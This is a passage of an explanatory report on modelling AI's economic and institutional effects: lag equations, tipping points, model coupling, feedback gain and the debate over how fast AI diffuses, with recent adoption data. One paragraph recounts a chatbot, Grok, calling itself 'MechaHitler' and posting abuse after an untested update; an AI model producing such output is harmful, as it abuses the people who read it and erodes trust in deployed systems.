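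For AI, the second shortcut has a more basic problem, because the fast variable may never settle. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) assumes that AI changes infinitely fast compared with human reasoning and knowledge, so it immediately reaches a ceiling that depends on the state of the system. This makes the equations much easier to solve, but nobody knows where such a ceiling would be, and if capability keeps growing, there is no settled value to use.

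### An institution that follows a technology

When the technology keeps moving, a modeller can calculate how far behind an institution will stay. Schlicht compares this situation to a target that "might move faster than the missile". Let T be the level of a technology, and I the level that an institution's rules are suited to. The simplest equation is

dI/dt = (T − I)/τ

where τ is the institution's timescale. If τ is 5 years and T stops rising, the institution closes 18 percent of the gap in one year, 45 percent in three and 63 percent in five. Holding it fixed is therefore reasonable for a forecast of a few months, but not for one of three years.

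Now let T grow at a steady rate g, and suppose that I settles at a constant fraction c of T. Then I grows at the rate g too, so

g·c·T = (T − c·T)/τ

which gives c = 1/(1 + gτ). Whatever the starting point, I/T approaches this fraction. The delay L is the time since the technology was at the level the institution has reached now. It satisfies e^(−gL) = 1/(1 + gτ), so

L = ln(1 + gτ)/g

Suppose the institution's adjustment time τ is 5 years and the technology's level T doubles every seven months, so that its growth rate g is 1.19 a year. The institution ends up at about 14 percent of the technology's level, with a delay of 1.6 years. If T doubles every four months, g is 2.08 a year and the institution ends up at only about 9 percent of the technology's level, but the delay shortens to 1.2 years.

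The delay shortens because the model assumes that the institution changes in proportion to the gap, however large the gap becomes. Faster technology therefore makes the institution change faster. In the long run the level of its rules also doubles every four months, so the institution lags behind the technology but changes just as fast. It is hard to think of a parliament that behaves this way.

### The unit of capability

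Suppose instead that the institution responds to the number of times the technology has doubled, which amounts to following the logarithm of T. Write J for the institution's level on this new scale:

dJ/dt = (ln T − J)/τ

Since ln T rises by g each year, J settles at gτ below it. A rise of gτ takes τ years, so J lags ln T by 5 years at any growth rate.

| T doubles every | Delay if the institution follows T | Level reached, as a share of T | Delay if it follows ln T | Level reached, as a share of T |
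|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.6 years | 14% | 5 years | 0.26% |
| 4 months | 1.2 years | 9% | 5 years | 0.003% |

The institution, its timescale and the technology are the same in both halves of the table, which differ only in the unit in which the institution registers capability. Yet faster progress shortens the lag in one half and makes no difference to it in the other. Measured as a share of T, the lag grows with faster progress in both.

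The right unit for measuring AI progress depends on what people in the institution react to. In GATE, the share of tasks that AI can do rises with the logarithm of computing power, so a legislature worried about jobs would respond to something close to ln T. Damage from accidents might grow in proportion to T. On a scale that ends at 1, as in Kim's S-curves, even a very slow institution eventually catches up. A claim that institutions are a certain number of years behind AI therefore means little without a specified unit.

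### When technical change speeds up

A real legislature can pass only so many laws in a year. Suppose its rules follow the logarithm of T as before, but can keep up with at most two doublings of T a year. If technology doubles every seven months, it doubles about 1.7 times a year, so the delay stays at 5 years. If it doubles every four months, it doubles three times a year. The rules then fall behind by one doubling each year, and the delay eventually grows by four months a year indefinitely. The limit of two is invented, and an actual legislature's limit would be difficult to measure.

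In this example, the legislature could adapt to any fixed level of technology, but it fails because the technology changes too quickly. Ecologists study a similar effect called rate-induced tipping. *Rate-induced tipping in complex high-dimensional ecological networks* (2023) describes how a system can collapse when conditions change faster than a critical rate, and *Rate-Induced Transitions in Networked Complex Adaptive Systems* (2023) extends the idea to societies. Even if people are endlessly inventive, problems can grow faster than people can devise solutions and put them into practice.

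Acceleration also affects quantities that a modeller had treated as fixed. *Autocatalytic knowledge dynamics in the AI era* (2026) separates the rate at which people and AI produce knowledge, which changes quickly, from the coefficients in its equations, which adapt slowly as knowledge accumulates. The paper warns that close to runaway growth the coefficients may change as quickly as the rate, in which case a modeller can't separate the two and has to solve for them together. No suitable data exist yet to calibrate the model, so it cannot be used to predict when that would happen.

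The timescale τ may depend on the speed of technology. Cunningham and colleagues think it plausible that the cost of a transition rises with its speed, and note that sudden jumps in capability leave less time to put technical and social safeguards in place. If rapid change overloads the people who write the rules, τ gets longer when it needs to be shorter.

### How a slow change can cause a sudden one

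Technology can also grow at a perfectly steady pace and still cause a sudden change elsewhere. Let x be public opinion about machine-made accounts, with negative values meaning that most people insist on a human accountant. Opinion follows

dx/dt = r(s + x − x³)

where s is the advantage of the software in price and accuracy, which grows slowly, and r is large, so opinion adjusts quickly. The term x − x³ represents conformity. Without any advantage on either side, it draws opinion to −1 or to 1, depending on which side already has the majority. The table shows where opinion settles if it starts at −1 and the software gradually improves.

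| Advantage of the software, s | Settled opinion, x |
|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 |
| 0.10 | −0.95 |
| 0.20 | −0.88 |
| 0.30 | −0.79 |
| 0.38 | −0.63 |
| 0.39 | 1.16 |

Opinion barely moves for a long time, then turns positive when s passes 0.385, because the negative settled state no longer exists. Making the software slightly worse again would not bring opinion back, because s would have to fall below −0.385. *Geometric Analysis of Ecological Models with Slow and Fast Processes* (Rinaldi and Scheffer, 2000) explains sudden shifts in lakes and other ecosystems in the same way.

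Both shortcuts get worse near the threshold. An analyst who holds s fixed at 0.38 will miss the reversal, even though s is about to change by only 0.01. Opinion also stops being fast. It takes about ten times as long to settle after a small disturbance when s is 0.38 as when s is 0, so it may not have reached the value that the second shortcut assigns to it.

Weak links matter more there too. An outside influence that adds 0.01 to s moves opinion by about 0.005 when s is 0, but reverses it when s is 0.38. Ringsmuth, Lade and Schlüter (2019), in *Cross-scale cooperation enables sustainable use of a common-pool resource*, found a similar effect in a model of two communities harvesting a shared resource. Restraint in one community leaves more for the other, which makes overharvesting there more profitable and can destroy its norm of restraint. Even weak social pressure from neighbours can prevent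 this. However, their "weak" links can be up to half as strong as those inside a community, so the model only partly tests Ando and Simon's result.

The fast variable often shows no sign that the slow one is getting worse. *Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026) includes a threshold for the collapse of human skill, much like Park and colleagues' model, and notes that people can finish their tasks sooner even while their skill declines. An accounting firm that tracked only how quickly its staff closed the books would see an improvement and miss the loss of skill until they had to do something unfamiliar.

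### When institutions move in weeks

An emergency can speed up change in one part of an institution while leaving the rest as slow as before. The Netherlands confirmed its first case of COVID-19 on 27 February 2020 and closed its schools on 16 March, less than three weeks later. The government changed a rule about attendance but left the curriculum and teacher training much as they were. Any model that gave the school system a timescale of years would have missed the closure. Williamson's scheme of slow and fast levels allows for such breaks.

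*Towards participatory multi-modeling for policy support across domains and scales* (Nespeca, Quax and colleagues, 2024) uses the Dutch school closures to show how to divide a problem between models. Modelling infections requires steps of days over a few years, while modelling the effect of lost schooling on children's later economic opportunities requires steps of years over several decades. Nespeca and colleagues consider it computationally unfeasible to simulate both in one model. The division is sensible, but both models should include the decision to close the schools, as a response to infections in the first and a cause of lost learning in the second.

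For AI, the same problem affects τ in the lag equation. A serious accident might cut τ from five years to a few weeks for emergency restrictions but leave it unchanged for liability law, so an average of the two values would be wrong for both.

### Why "culture is slow" is an unsafe assumption

The age of a custom is a poor guide to how quickly it can end, although modellers have good reasons to treat culture as the slowest variable, since many customs are centuries old. Chinese families bound their daughters' feet for roughly a thousand years. Researchers who surveyed families in Dingxian, a rural county in northern China, found that nearly all women born before 1890 had bound feet and that no girls born after 1919 did.

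Conformity helps explain why foot-binding lasted so long and ended so quickly. Parents bound their daughters' feet largely because they feared the girls could not otherwise marry well, so no family wanted to stop alone. Reformers formed associations whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. Once enough families had joined, the reason for the practice disappeared. *Social tipping processes for sustainability* (2020) identifies such changes by their speed compared with the system's normal pace, and notes that a fairly small disturbance can trigger them.

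Thirty years is still a long time compared with the pace of AI development. Some habits change much faster. In March 2020, people in many countries stopped shaking hands within a few weeks, and many resumed later. A slow timescale for all of culture would be wrong for habits like this, but a fast one would be just as wrong for foot-binding before 1890, when a modeller with centuries of data would have had good reason to treat the custom as fixed.

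## What goes wrong when models of different kinds are joined?

A modeller who puts accounting fees and licensing law in separate models, because they change at different speeds, eventually has to join the models. Programming the connection is often easier than making them consistent. Models from different disciplines can rest on contradictory assumptions about what people know, or define a word such as "adoption" differently, and the joined program will usually run despite these contradictions.

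### Three degrees of coupling

*Integrating and validating urban simulation models* (Raimbault, 2021) notes that modellers have no clear definition of coupling. If one model simply passes its results to another, the paper calls the coupling weak. Strong coupling can mean that the models exchange results at every time step, or that a single larger model contains both.

The three methods can give different answers. Suppose that in a growth model, the share of accounting work done by software is a = 0.8 − 0.5r, where r is the strictness of the rules on a scale from 0 to 1. In a model of voters, r = 0.6a, because people want stricter rules as the software spreads.

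| Method | Share of work done by software | Strictness of the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Pass results once, from the growth model to the voters | 80% | 0.48 |
| Send them round a second time | 56% | 0.34 |
| Send them round a third time | 63% | 0.38 |
| Solve both equations together | 62% | 0.37 |

Passing results between the models only once gives too high a share because the growth model never receives the new rules. Repeating the exchange brings the results closer to the joint solution, since each round leaves 30 percent of the previous error. If voters and firms reacted much more strongly, each round would increase the error, and the exchange would never converge even though a joint solution existed.

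Integrated assessment models typically connect climate and the economy in one direction only, according to Donges, Lucht and colleagues (2017), in *The technosphere in Earth system analysis*. An older exception is World3, the model behind the 1972 book *The Limits to Growth*. Its five sectors (population, capital, agriculture, non-renewable resources and pollution) affect one another, and no planner chooses the path.

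### Four design steps and a pandemic

Nespeca and colleagues distinguish between connecting existing models and designing the whole system before building any of its parts. They recommend the second approach for new problems, because existing models may leave out whatever makes the problem new. They illustrate their four-step procedure with the Dutch school closures during COVID-19.

1. **Draw the causes.** They drew a diagram with 21 links between factors such as infections, contacts at school, learning and family income.
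2. **Divide the diagram by scale.** For each factor they decided how often to calculate it and how long to follow it. This produced a short-term part for the pandemic and a long-term part for pupils' later careers.
3. **Choose a type of model for each part.** They chose an agent-based model for infections, partly because an epidemic ends with its last case. In a model with continuous quantities, a tenth of an infected person can start it again. For the long term they chose system dynamics, because nobody has data on the future careers of individual pupils.
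4. **Specify the exchange.** They set out which results pass between the models, when, and how to convert them.

The agent-based model simulated 1,000 people for two years. Its result for learning then set the starting point of the long-term model:

share of highly skilled pupils = share before the pandemic × (actual learning / learning without the pandemic)

If the share was 30 percent and pupils learned 90 percent of what they normally would, it falls to 27 percent.

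In the simulations, school closures reduced infections only if they began as soon as each infected person was passing the virus to more than one other person on average. Closures that began only once a tenth of the population had caught it were practically useless. Early and late closures both harmed pupils' later skills and incomes.

Nespeca and colleagues present this as an illustration, not an assessment of school closures. That caution is needed because the entire long-term result depends on the conversion formula's assumption that a 10 percent loss of learning means 10 percent fewer highly skilled pupils. The procedure makes such assumptions easy to find but provides no evidence for them. Nespeca and colleagues also leave open how uncertainty spreads from one model to the next.

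### A planner who knows how people will vote

Joining GATE to an agent-based model of voters and firms seems a natural way to give it the legislature it lacks. *Statistical Model Checking of the Island Model* (2026) explains that agents in such models differ from one another and deal with only some of the others, and that the economy need not be in equilibrium. The firms in these models look ahead in a much simpler way than GATE's single planner, who foresees the future. In most of the models of the economy and the environment that *Agent-based Integrated Assessment Models* (2023) compares, firms base their investment on the demand they expect.

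The planner in one model has to know the 2035 tax on AI chips before deciding how many chips to buy in 2027. Voters choose that tax in 2035, after seeing how much unemployment the planner's investment has caused. The researcher can guess the tax, run both models, and correct the guess until it matches the tax the voters choose. The planner then responds in 2027 to a tax that no voter has yet considered, while the firms in the other model don't know the tax is coming.

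Sometimes every guess about the tax proves wrong. Suppose voters introduce the tax only if unemployment passes 10 percent. If the planner expects no tax, they invest heavily, unemployment reaches 12 percent, and voters introduce the tax. If the planner expects the tax, they invest less, unemployment stops at 8 percent, and voters don't introduce it.

One solution is to let the planner look only a few years ahead, assume that current law will continue, and make a new plan every year. This fits much better with voters who react to events. But it removes the perfect foresight behind GATE's baseline results, so the researcher could no longer assume that those results hold.

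### Two meanings of adoption

In GATE, computing power determines which tasks AI can do, and the planner uses AI wherever it is worthwhile. The agent-based model might instead count the firms that have bought AI software. If all firms are the same size, and 60 percent of them have bought the software and use it for a fifth of their tasks, AI is doing 12 percent of all tasks.

A researcher who entered 60 percent in GATE instead of 12 would get very different results. At GATE's default settings, if displaced workers never find other jobs, automating 12 percent of tasks can raise output to at most 1.14 times its level without automation, while automating 60 percent can raise it to at most 2.5 times. Both inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, so the software would not detect the mistake. Raimbault recommends that modellers write down what each variable means before they join models.

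### Average incomes and actual voters

GATE has one representative household, but elections depend on how gains and losses are distributed. Suppose 100 voters each earn $50,000. After automation, 60 of them earn $45,000 and 40 earn $80,000. Average income has risen 18 percent, to $59,000, but most voters are poorer.

If GATE passes only the average to the voters, the researcher has to add a rule for dividing it among them, and that rule may decide the election. Economists who study carbon taxes have the same problem. *Modelling Distributional Impacts of Carbon Taxation* (Linden, O'Donoghue and Sologon, 2026) describes two ways of dealing with it. One is to include many kinds of household in the economic model, such as 100 rural and 100 urban types. The other is to pass the economic results to a microsimulation, which calculates the effect on each household in a survey. The second keeps more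 detail, but households' reactions don't affect the economy unless the modeller adds a link back to the economic model.

### Delays counted twice, and clocks that disagree

Economists often estimate adjustment costs, like those GATE puts on buying chips quickly, from how slowly firms invested in the past. Suppose firms took six years to respond to a cheaper technology, four because suppliers had to expand and two because staff needed retraining. A growth model fitted to all six years already includes the retraining. If the firms in an agent-based model then spend another two years retraining, the joined model counts the retraining twice and has a delay of eight years, although each model matched the data separately. Regulation can also be counted twice, if the planner already invests less to allow for the risk of regulation and the voters then introduce it.

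The models may also run on different time steps. The environmental modeller Voinov (2014) said in a talk that each model has its own "clock". GATE's planner decides once a year, while *Modelling Socio-Technical Transition Patterns and Pathways* (Bergman, Haxeltine and colleagues, 2008) uses 600 monthly steps to cover 50 years. If unemployment is 9 percent for three months and 3 percent for the other nine, the yearly average is 4.5 percent, so voters who would protest at 8 percent do so in a monthly model but not in one that receives yearly averages.

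When models exchange results infrequently, this can also create swings that neither model predicts. In the first table, the share of work done by software went from 80 percent to 56 and then 63. If each exchange represented a year, this would look like a boom and a crash in accounting software, but it would come entirely from voters and firms reacting to the previous year's figures.

### How feedback magnifies an error

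Suppose an extra dollar invested in AI raises profits and public confidence enough to attract another f dollars of investment. Those attract f² dollars more, and so on. The number f is the loop gain, and if it lies between −1 and 1 the total response is

1 + f + f² + … = 1/(1 − f)

*Why Is Climate Sensitivity So Unpredictable?* (Roe and Baker, 2007) applies this formula to global warming. Without feedbacks, doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by about 1.2 °C. With f between 0.41 and 0.73, the warming would be 2 to 4.5 °C.

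| Loop gain f | Total response | Response after two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.75 |
| 0.7 | 3.3 | 2.2 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 2.4 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 2.7 |

If f is between 0.7 and 0.9, the response is therefore between 3.3 and 10. The error is also lopsided, since lowering f from 0.8 to 0.7 reduces the response by 1.7, while raising it to 0.9 increases the response by 5. Roe and Baker show that a small error in f is multiplied by roughly the square of the response, which is 25 when f is 0.8.

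This matters for joined models because f is the sum of the contributions of separate loops. If a researcher measures the investment loop precisely but guesses the effect of public opinion, the full error in the guess carries over to f, even if public opinion contributes little.

Roe and Baker concluded that better measurement would do little to narrow the range of possible warming. Their conclusion does not apply to every use of the formula. If research narrowed f from 0.7–0.9 to 0.75–0.85, the range of responses would shrink from 3.3–10 to 4–6.7, about 40% as wide.

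The length of the forecast also matters. If each round of a loop through legislation takes five years, only two rounds fit into a decade. The response by then is 2.2 if f is 0.7 and 2.7 if f is 0.9, so a ten-year forecast can be fairly accurate even with a poor estimate of f for a slow loop. A loop inside AI research that takes a few months per round would go through most of its rounds in that time.

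The formula also assumes that f stays the same however large the response becomes. *Another Look at Climate Sensitivity* (2010) criticises Roe and Baker on this point, arguing that their conclusions don't extend to systems with strongly nonlinear feedbacks. Public opinion that changes little for years and then reverses would be such a system. Once f reaches 1, the sum has no limit and the formula gives no answer.

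### Which models can represent a transition?

In *Modelling Sustainability Transitions*, Köhler, de Haan and colleagues (2018) reviewed six families of models used to study changes such as the move away from fossil fuels. They checked whether the models could represent nonlinear change, qualitatively different states of society, changing values and norms, differences between actors, several scales at once, and unpredictable events.

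| Family | Main strengths | Main limits in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Energy-economy and integrated assessment models | Detailed technology and markets, several scales | Norms change only if the modeller changes them, and there are few kinds of actor |
| Evolutionary economics | Varied firms and consumers, competition, lock-in | Few models of whole economies |
| Complex systems models | Abrupt shifts from one state to another | Little work on norms or different social groups |
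| Agent-based models | Differences between actors, patterns nobody programmed directly | Each model usually covers only a few of the six features |
| System dynamics | Feedbacks, delays, processes at different speeds | Groups appear mainly as totals |
| Socio-ecological models | Links between society and nature | Their wide scope easily makes them very complex |

All six families handle nonlinear change well but are weakest at representing qualitatively different states and changing norms. Köhler and colleagues explain that a programmer has to specify the variables in advance, whereas real transitions produce new ones. For example, a model of today's accounting profession has no variable for a public body that certifies accounting software, because such a body might not exist until something goes wrong.

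Agent-based models can in principle represent all six features, but the available data are insufficient, and the models become unmanageable as modellers add detail. The ratings are the reviewers' own judgments of what each family of models can represent, not of how accurately it does so. Köhler had also helped build one of the reviewed models, by Bergman and colleagues.

That model, which combines agents with system dynamics, reproduced four types of historical transition, including the changes from sailing ships to steamships and from carriages to cars. But Bergman and colleagues adapted its parameters and rules for each case, so the results show that the framework is flexible, but not that one set of rules explains all four. They describe the model as an aid to thinking and don't claim that it can make predictions.

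Agent-based models of whole economies have become more common in policy institutions, according to *BeforeIT.jl* (2025), though they often still need more computing power and calibration than equilibrium models. *Statistical Model Checking of the Island Model* uses automated tests to establish, with a stated level of confidence, how such a simulation behaves. These tests cannot show whether real voters behave the same way.

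### The case for and against large joint models

Large joint models can expose contradictions between separate forecasts. A revenue forecast for AI companies may assume that millions of households will pay for their products, while a job market forecast assumes that many of the same households have lost their wages. Each can look reasonable until both have to use the same figure for household income. Voinov, Perez and colleagues (2020) argue that integrated modelling can help explain problems that no single discipline could treat. Donges and colleagues add that societies can turn away from large technologies, as they did with the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. A model that takes technology as given cannot produce such a decision.

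Critics reply that joining models adds parameters faster than data can determine them. Raimbault writes that coupling "mechanically increases the number of parameters". Suppose two models have 20 parameters each and joining them adds five more. Testing every combination of a low, a middle and a high value for each parameter takes about 3.5 billion runs for one model and about 3 × 10²¹ for the pair. Modellers can run a sample of these combinations, but sampling can't replace missing data. Even Moore and colleagues had historical data for only half of the parameters they varied in their climate model.

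Voinov is also critical of joining models. In *Model integration*, Voinov (2013) warns of "integronsters", joined models that work well as software but may be useless as models. In *Integronsters and the special role of data*, he adds that a change that once affected a single model now spreads through the whole joined system. For example, if one team revises its estimate of AI capability, another may have to recalibrate its model of voters.

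The two sides are partly talking about different stages of the work. Teams can find many contradictions before they run anything, while they draw a shared diagram and agree on definitions. Most of the trouble with parameters comes later, when they calibrate and run the joined model. It therefore makes sense to design the whole system together but connect only the parts for which there are data. Voinov suggests checking the information passed between models against observations. For instance, if the agent-based model predicts how many firms will buy accounting software, the researcher can compare that number with sales records before passing it on, but no equivalent record exists for how a legislature responds to mass unemployment caused by AI.

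### Small models and separate models

A small model with few feedbacks avoids most of these problems. The two equations at the start of this section contain three numbers, and a reader can change any of them and see the effect. If voters react 50 percent more strongly, so that r = 0.9a, the share of work done by software falls from 62 to 55 percent. But a reader can't tell from a small model what it leaves out. Kim's two S-curves, for example, omit the effect of law on adoption.

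Researchers can also keep models separate and compare their results. In a presentation on a project at the research institute IIASA, Rovenskaya proposed a test of whether two models are compatible. Each model gives a distribution of possible results, and the researcher calculates their joint distribution. If it is narrower than the separate distributions, the models are compatible and the average of the joint distribution can serve as the estimate. If it is wider, the models are incompatible.

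With enough models, a researcher can also look for the causes of disagreement. Linden and colleagues collected 217 estimates from 75 papers on whether carbon taxes fall hardest on the poor. In France, four studies found that they do and one found the opposite. Estimates were less likely to show a heavier burden on the poor if the model taxed emissions from imported goods or used older data. Whether to tax those emissions is a policy choice, but the effect of older data shows that the answer can also depend on which survey was available.

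Comparing models works only when they predict the same thing. A growth model and a model of public opinion don't, so comparing them cannot show how wages and votes affect each other. Agreement between models can also mislead when they share an assumption. GATE's automation rule comes from Davidson's model, so similar dates for full automation from the two would be weak evidence that the rule is right.

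## Will firms and institutions adapt to AI faster than they did to earlier technologies?

Any model that links AI progress to the economy and the law must estimate how long firms and public bodies take to adapt, and researchers' estimates differ by decades. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, expects AI to become capable enough within about ten years to overcome most of the obstacles that slowed earlier technologies.

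### Four stages with different speed limits

Narayanan and Kapoor split the path from the laboratory to society into invention, application, adoption and adaptation. The table follows Narayanan's slides for *AI as Normal Technology*, a presentation to a World Bank conference.

| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What limits its speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd into the same few ideas |
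| Application | An AI code editor | Experiments on how much a product helps its users | A capable model can still be too unreliable to sell |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys of use | Users need time to learn, and risky uses need safety checks |
| Adaptation | Products tailored to each person | Economic statistics | Organisations, laws and norms have to change |

Early stages also depend on lessons from later ones. *Lab vs. Life*, an essay on the theory, illustrates this with two AI systems. AlphaZero became better at chess than any human after three hours of playing against itself. Waymo's self-driving cars have been in development for about twenty years because each stage requires painstaking field trials. Most office work probably lies between the two. Developers can train bookkeeping software on simulated companies, but they can discover a client's unusual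 habits only after the client starts using it.

In a companion essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor complain that people confuse deployment with diffusion. OpenAI can give hundreds of millions of people a new model in a day. But almost a year after it added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1 percent of users chose one on any given day. Most American doctors said they used AI, but that included using it to transcribe dictated notes. Only about 12 percent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent the year before.

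Their main claim is that many of the limits lie outside the technology, so improving the technology does not remove them. Air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century equipment, although the drawbacks of not modernising it are obvious. They therefore think that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about their theory. This is consistent, since the theory allows for rapid progress in the laboratory, but only evidence from the last two stages can then count heavily against it.

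### The case for faster adaptation

In their review for RAND, Sarma and colleagues call this dispute the "diffusion crux" and ask how quickly the economy and society would change if AI could do most economically valuable work at least as well as people.

Those who expect rapid change argue that such a system could integrate itself into a firm, whereas people had to redesign factories around the electric motor. For example, an AI system might convert an accounting firm's old records, learn the firm's rules on the job, write the new procedures and train the staff. They also argue that competition would add pressure to adopt AI, because firms that waited would lose clients to those that didn't, and governments would worry about falling behind other countries.

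Those who expect slow change reply that regulators still have to approve products, courts have to settle who is liable, and factories and robots take time to build. Workers and voters may also resist. Sarma and colleagues list organised campaigns to pause AI development among the things that could slow change.

The integration argument is much stronger for some of these obstacles than for others. Converting records is ordinary cognitive work that an AI capable of accounting can probably do. Drafting a new licensing law is also cognitive work, but this is a small part of what makes legislation slow. Legislators also have to agree on the law, and those who represent accountants may oppose it.

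The AI Futures Project rejects this way of listing obstacles. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, its reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, it expects AI to start improving itself within two to ten years and eventually to become so capable that claims about what it can't do are irrelevant. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that self-improvement changes a system's technical design but leaves the external limits in place. They admit in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and is more likely to be if AI does improve itself.

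In its reply, the AI Futures Project also disputes the idea that people are too cautious to adopt unreliable AI quickly. It recounts that the owner of a major social network released an untested update of its chatbot, Grok, which called itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours. The company briefly took it down, and people went on asking it factual questions after it returned. This is good evidence that many people tolerate serious errors in a free chatbot, but weaker evidence about hospitals or auditors, where someone can lose a licence over a mistake. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted slow diffusion most firmly for such high-stakes work.

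Narayanan and Kapoor questioned whether generative AI was spreading faster than the personal computer, since many people who had tried it used it rarely. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 critique, argues that smartphones, search engines and social media are closer parallels, and that these took years rather than decades to take off. It adds that slow adoption is mainly evidence about institutions rather than AI itself. But it also concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035, which matters a great deal when choosing a model's timescale.

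Sarma and colleagues doubt that current evidence can settle the matter. In a randomised trial by METR, experienced programmers took 19 percent longer with early-2025 AI tools than without them, but believed the tools had made them 20 percent faster. Research on Denmark found hardly any effect of AI on the labour market up to early 2024. Both results are consistent with slow diffusion, but the Danish one is also consistent with the early part of a productivity J-curve. Those who expect rapid change can also argue that neither result has much bearing on systems that could handle their own integration, so each side has a principled reason to discount the data so far.

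### What a 30 percent human share does to the speed of a project

A simple calculation shows how much depends on this disagreement. Suppose a project takes 100 days, of which 30 go on human approval and reorganisation. If AI does the other 70 days of work in no time at all, the project still takes 30 days, so it is only 3.3 times as fast. In general,

gain = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

where h is the human share of the original time and s is how many times faster AI makes the rest. Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law, which they use to work out how much a program gains from extra processors.

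The table shows the gain for the 100-day project, first with the human part unchanged and then with two shorter versions.

| Speed of the other work | Human part stays at 30 days | Human part falls to 15 days | Human part falls to 3 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times faster | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| 10 times faster | 2.7 | 4.5 | 10 |
| 100 times faster | 3.3 | 6.4 | 27 |
| Unlimited | 3.3 | 6.7 | 33 |

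Once AI does its part of the work ten times faster, further improvements in AI alone add little. Unlimited AI speed would raise the overall speedup only from 2.7 times to 3.3, while halving the human part instead would raise it to 4.5. Whether the human share can fall therefore matters more than almost any forecast of AI capability.

There are good reasons to expect the time people take to fall somewhat. With the other work ten times faster, people account for 30 of the remaining 37 days, or 81 percent of the project. Managers who ignored a slow approval process when it was a minor part of the schedule will then notice it. Reorganisation also largely happens only once. Suppose that reorganising the team takes 20 of the 30 days and approvals take 10. The next similar project would take 80 days without AI and could take as few as 10 with it, an eightfold speedup.

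But the human part can also grow. *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* (Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes bottlenecks in the legal profession that better AI does not remove. Rules against practising law without a licence may keep consumers from using AI for legal help. Law is also adversarial, so if both sides can produce documents more cheaply, they may produce more, and somebody has to read them. The Berkman Klein Center's 2026 summary of the article lists errors in human oversight as another bottleneck. If extra paperwork doubled the human part of the 100-day project to 60 days, the project would be only about 1.7 times as fast, even if AI did the rest instantly.

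The RAND review is an example of a project divided between AI and people. Sarma and colleagues disclose that language models did most of the drafting, while researchers directed the work, reviewed it, checked the facts and revised it over many iterations. They don't say how long each part took, which one would need to know to estimate h.

How much checking remains will depend on reliability and on the law. A firm whose software makes very few mistakes could check one set of accounts in ten instead of all of them, unless the law requires a person to sign each one. A firm could also stop checking even if its software hasn't improved, and then h would fall and the errors would reach clients. Keeping h at 30 percent largely assumes Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion, while letting it fall to zero as AI improves assumes the AI Futures Project's. A better model would let h respond to error rates,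 liability and competition, though nobody yet has good estimates of how strong these effects are.

### What the newest data measure

The US Census Bureau surveys firms every two weeks and asks whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, found that 18 percent of firms used it in at least one business function between November 2025 and January 2026. The figure was higher when weighted by employment, at 32 percent, because large firms use AI more. By July 2026 the share of firms had reached 22 percent, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future*. These figures measure early adoption, since a firm counts as a user whether it has rebuilt its business around AI or only asked a chatbot to rewrite one advertisement.

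Older Census figures are not comparable with newer ones because the Bureau changed its question in November 2025. It used to ask about AI in producing goods or services, and now asks about its use in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026). Poleg marks the break in *Firms using AI*, a chart of the series, and warns against reading the jump as growth. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, reports that adoption on the old question rose by 68 percent in the year to September 2025. The rise from 18 to 22 percent on the new question works out at about 35 percent a year. The slowdown may be real, but the new question started from a higher level of adoption, where growth in percentage terms is harder.

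If adoption follows a logistic curve through these two points, the share of firms using AI would rise from 22 percent to half in a little over three years. The published percentages are whole numbers, and rounding alone leaves a range of about two and a half to four and a half years. Electric motors took about ten years to go from 22 percent to half of American factory power, so on this evidence AI is spreading around three times as fast. But the comparison overstates AI's relative speed, because factories had to install motors and run machines with them to raise that share, while a firm can count as an AI user after very little effort.

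Firms have been fairly good at predicting their own adoption. In the winter survey, they expected the share using AI to reach 22 percent within six months, which is about what happened. The Federal Reserve found the same for early 2025, when around 9 percent of firms planned to use AI within six months and about that share were using it by the end of June. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 20 to 23 percent of firms surveyed from December to May expected to be using AI six months later, so American firms do not yet expect a sudden rise in adoption.

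Surveys of workers show higher AI use than surveys of firms. Allen reports that about 41 percent of individuals said in November 2025 that they used generative AI for work. Part of the difference is that large firms employ more people and are more likely to use AI. Poleg's dashboard of Census data to August 2026 shows that roughly one-fifth of the smallest firms use AI, compared with more than one-third of the largest. Some employees may also use AI without telling the manager who fills in the firm's survey.

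A yes-or-no question also does not measure how much more a firm uses AI after first trying it. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) used records from ChatGPT Enterprise, the version OpenAI sells to organisations. The amount of text it produced for customers grew about sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026, and about half of this growth came from organisations that had already adopted it. This growth is far faster than in the Census series. However, the amount of text is still a measure of adoption, not of finished work, and longer answers increase it even if nobody reads them. All the researchers were OpenAI employees or paid contractors, and customers of one leading product are not typical firms.

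McKinsey's August 2026 survey, *The state of AI in 2026*, has data on the last two stages. Among companies with revenue above $1 billion, 40 percent said they were scaling up AI agents, compared with 27 percent a year earlier. But the share of respondents who reported any effect on earnings before interest and tax stayed at 37 percent. Earnings are a reasonable but imperfect sign of adaptation. If every firm in an industry reorganises and cuts its costs, and competition passes the savings on to customers, earnings may not change. The survey data are also self-reported.

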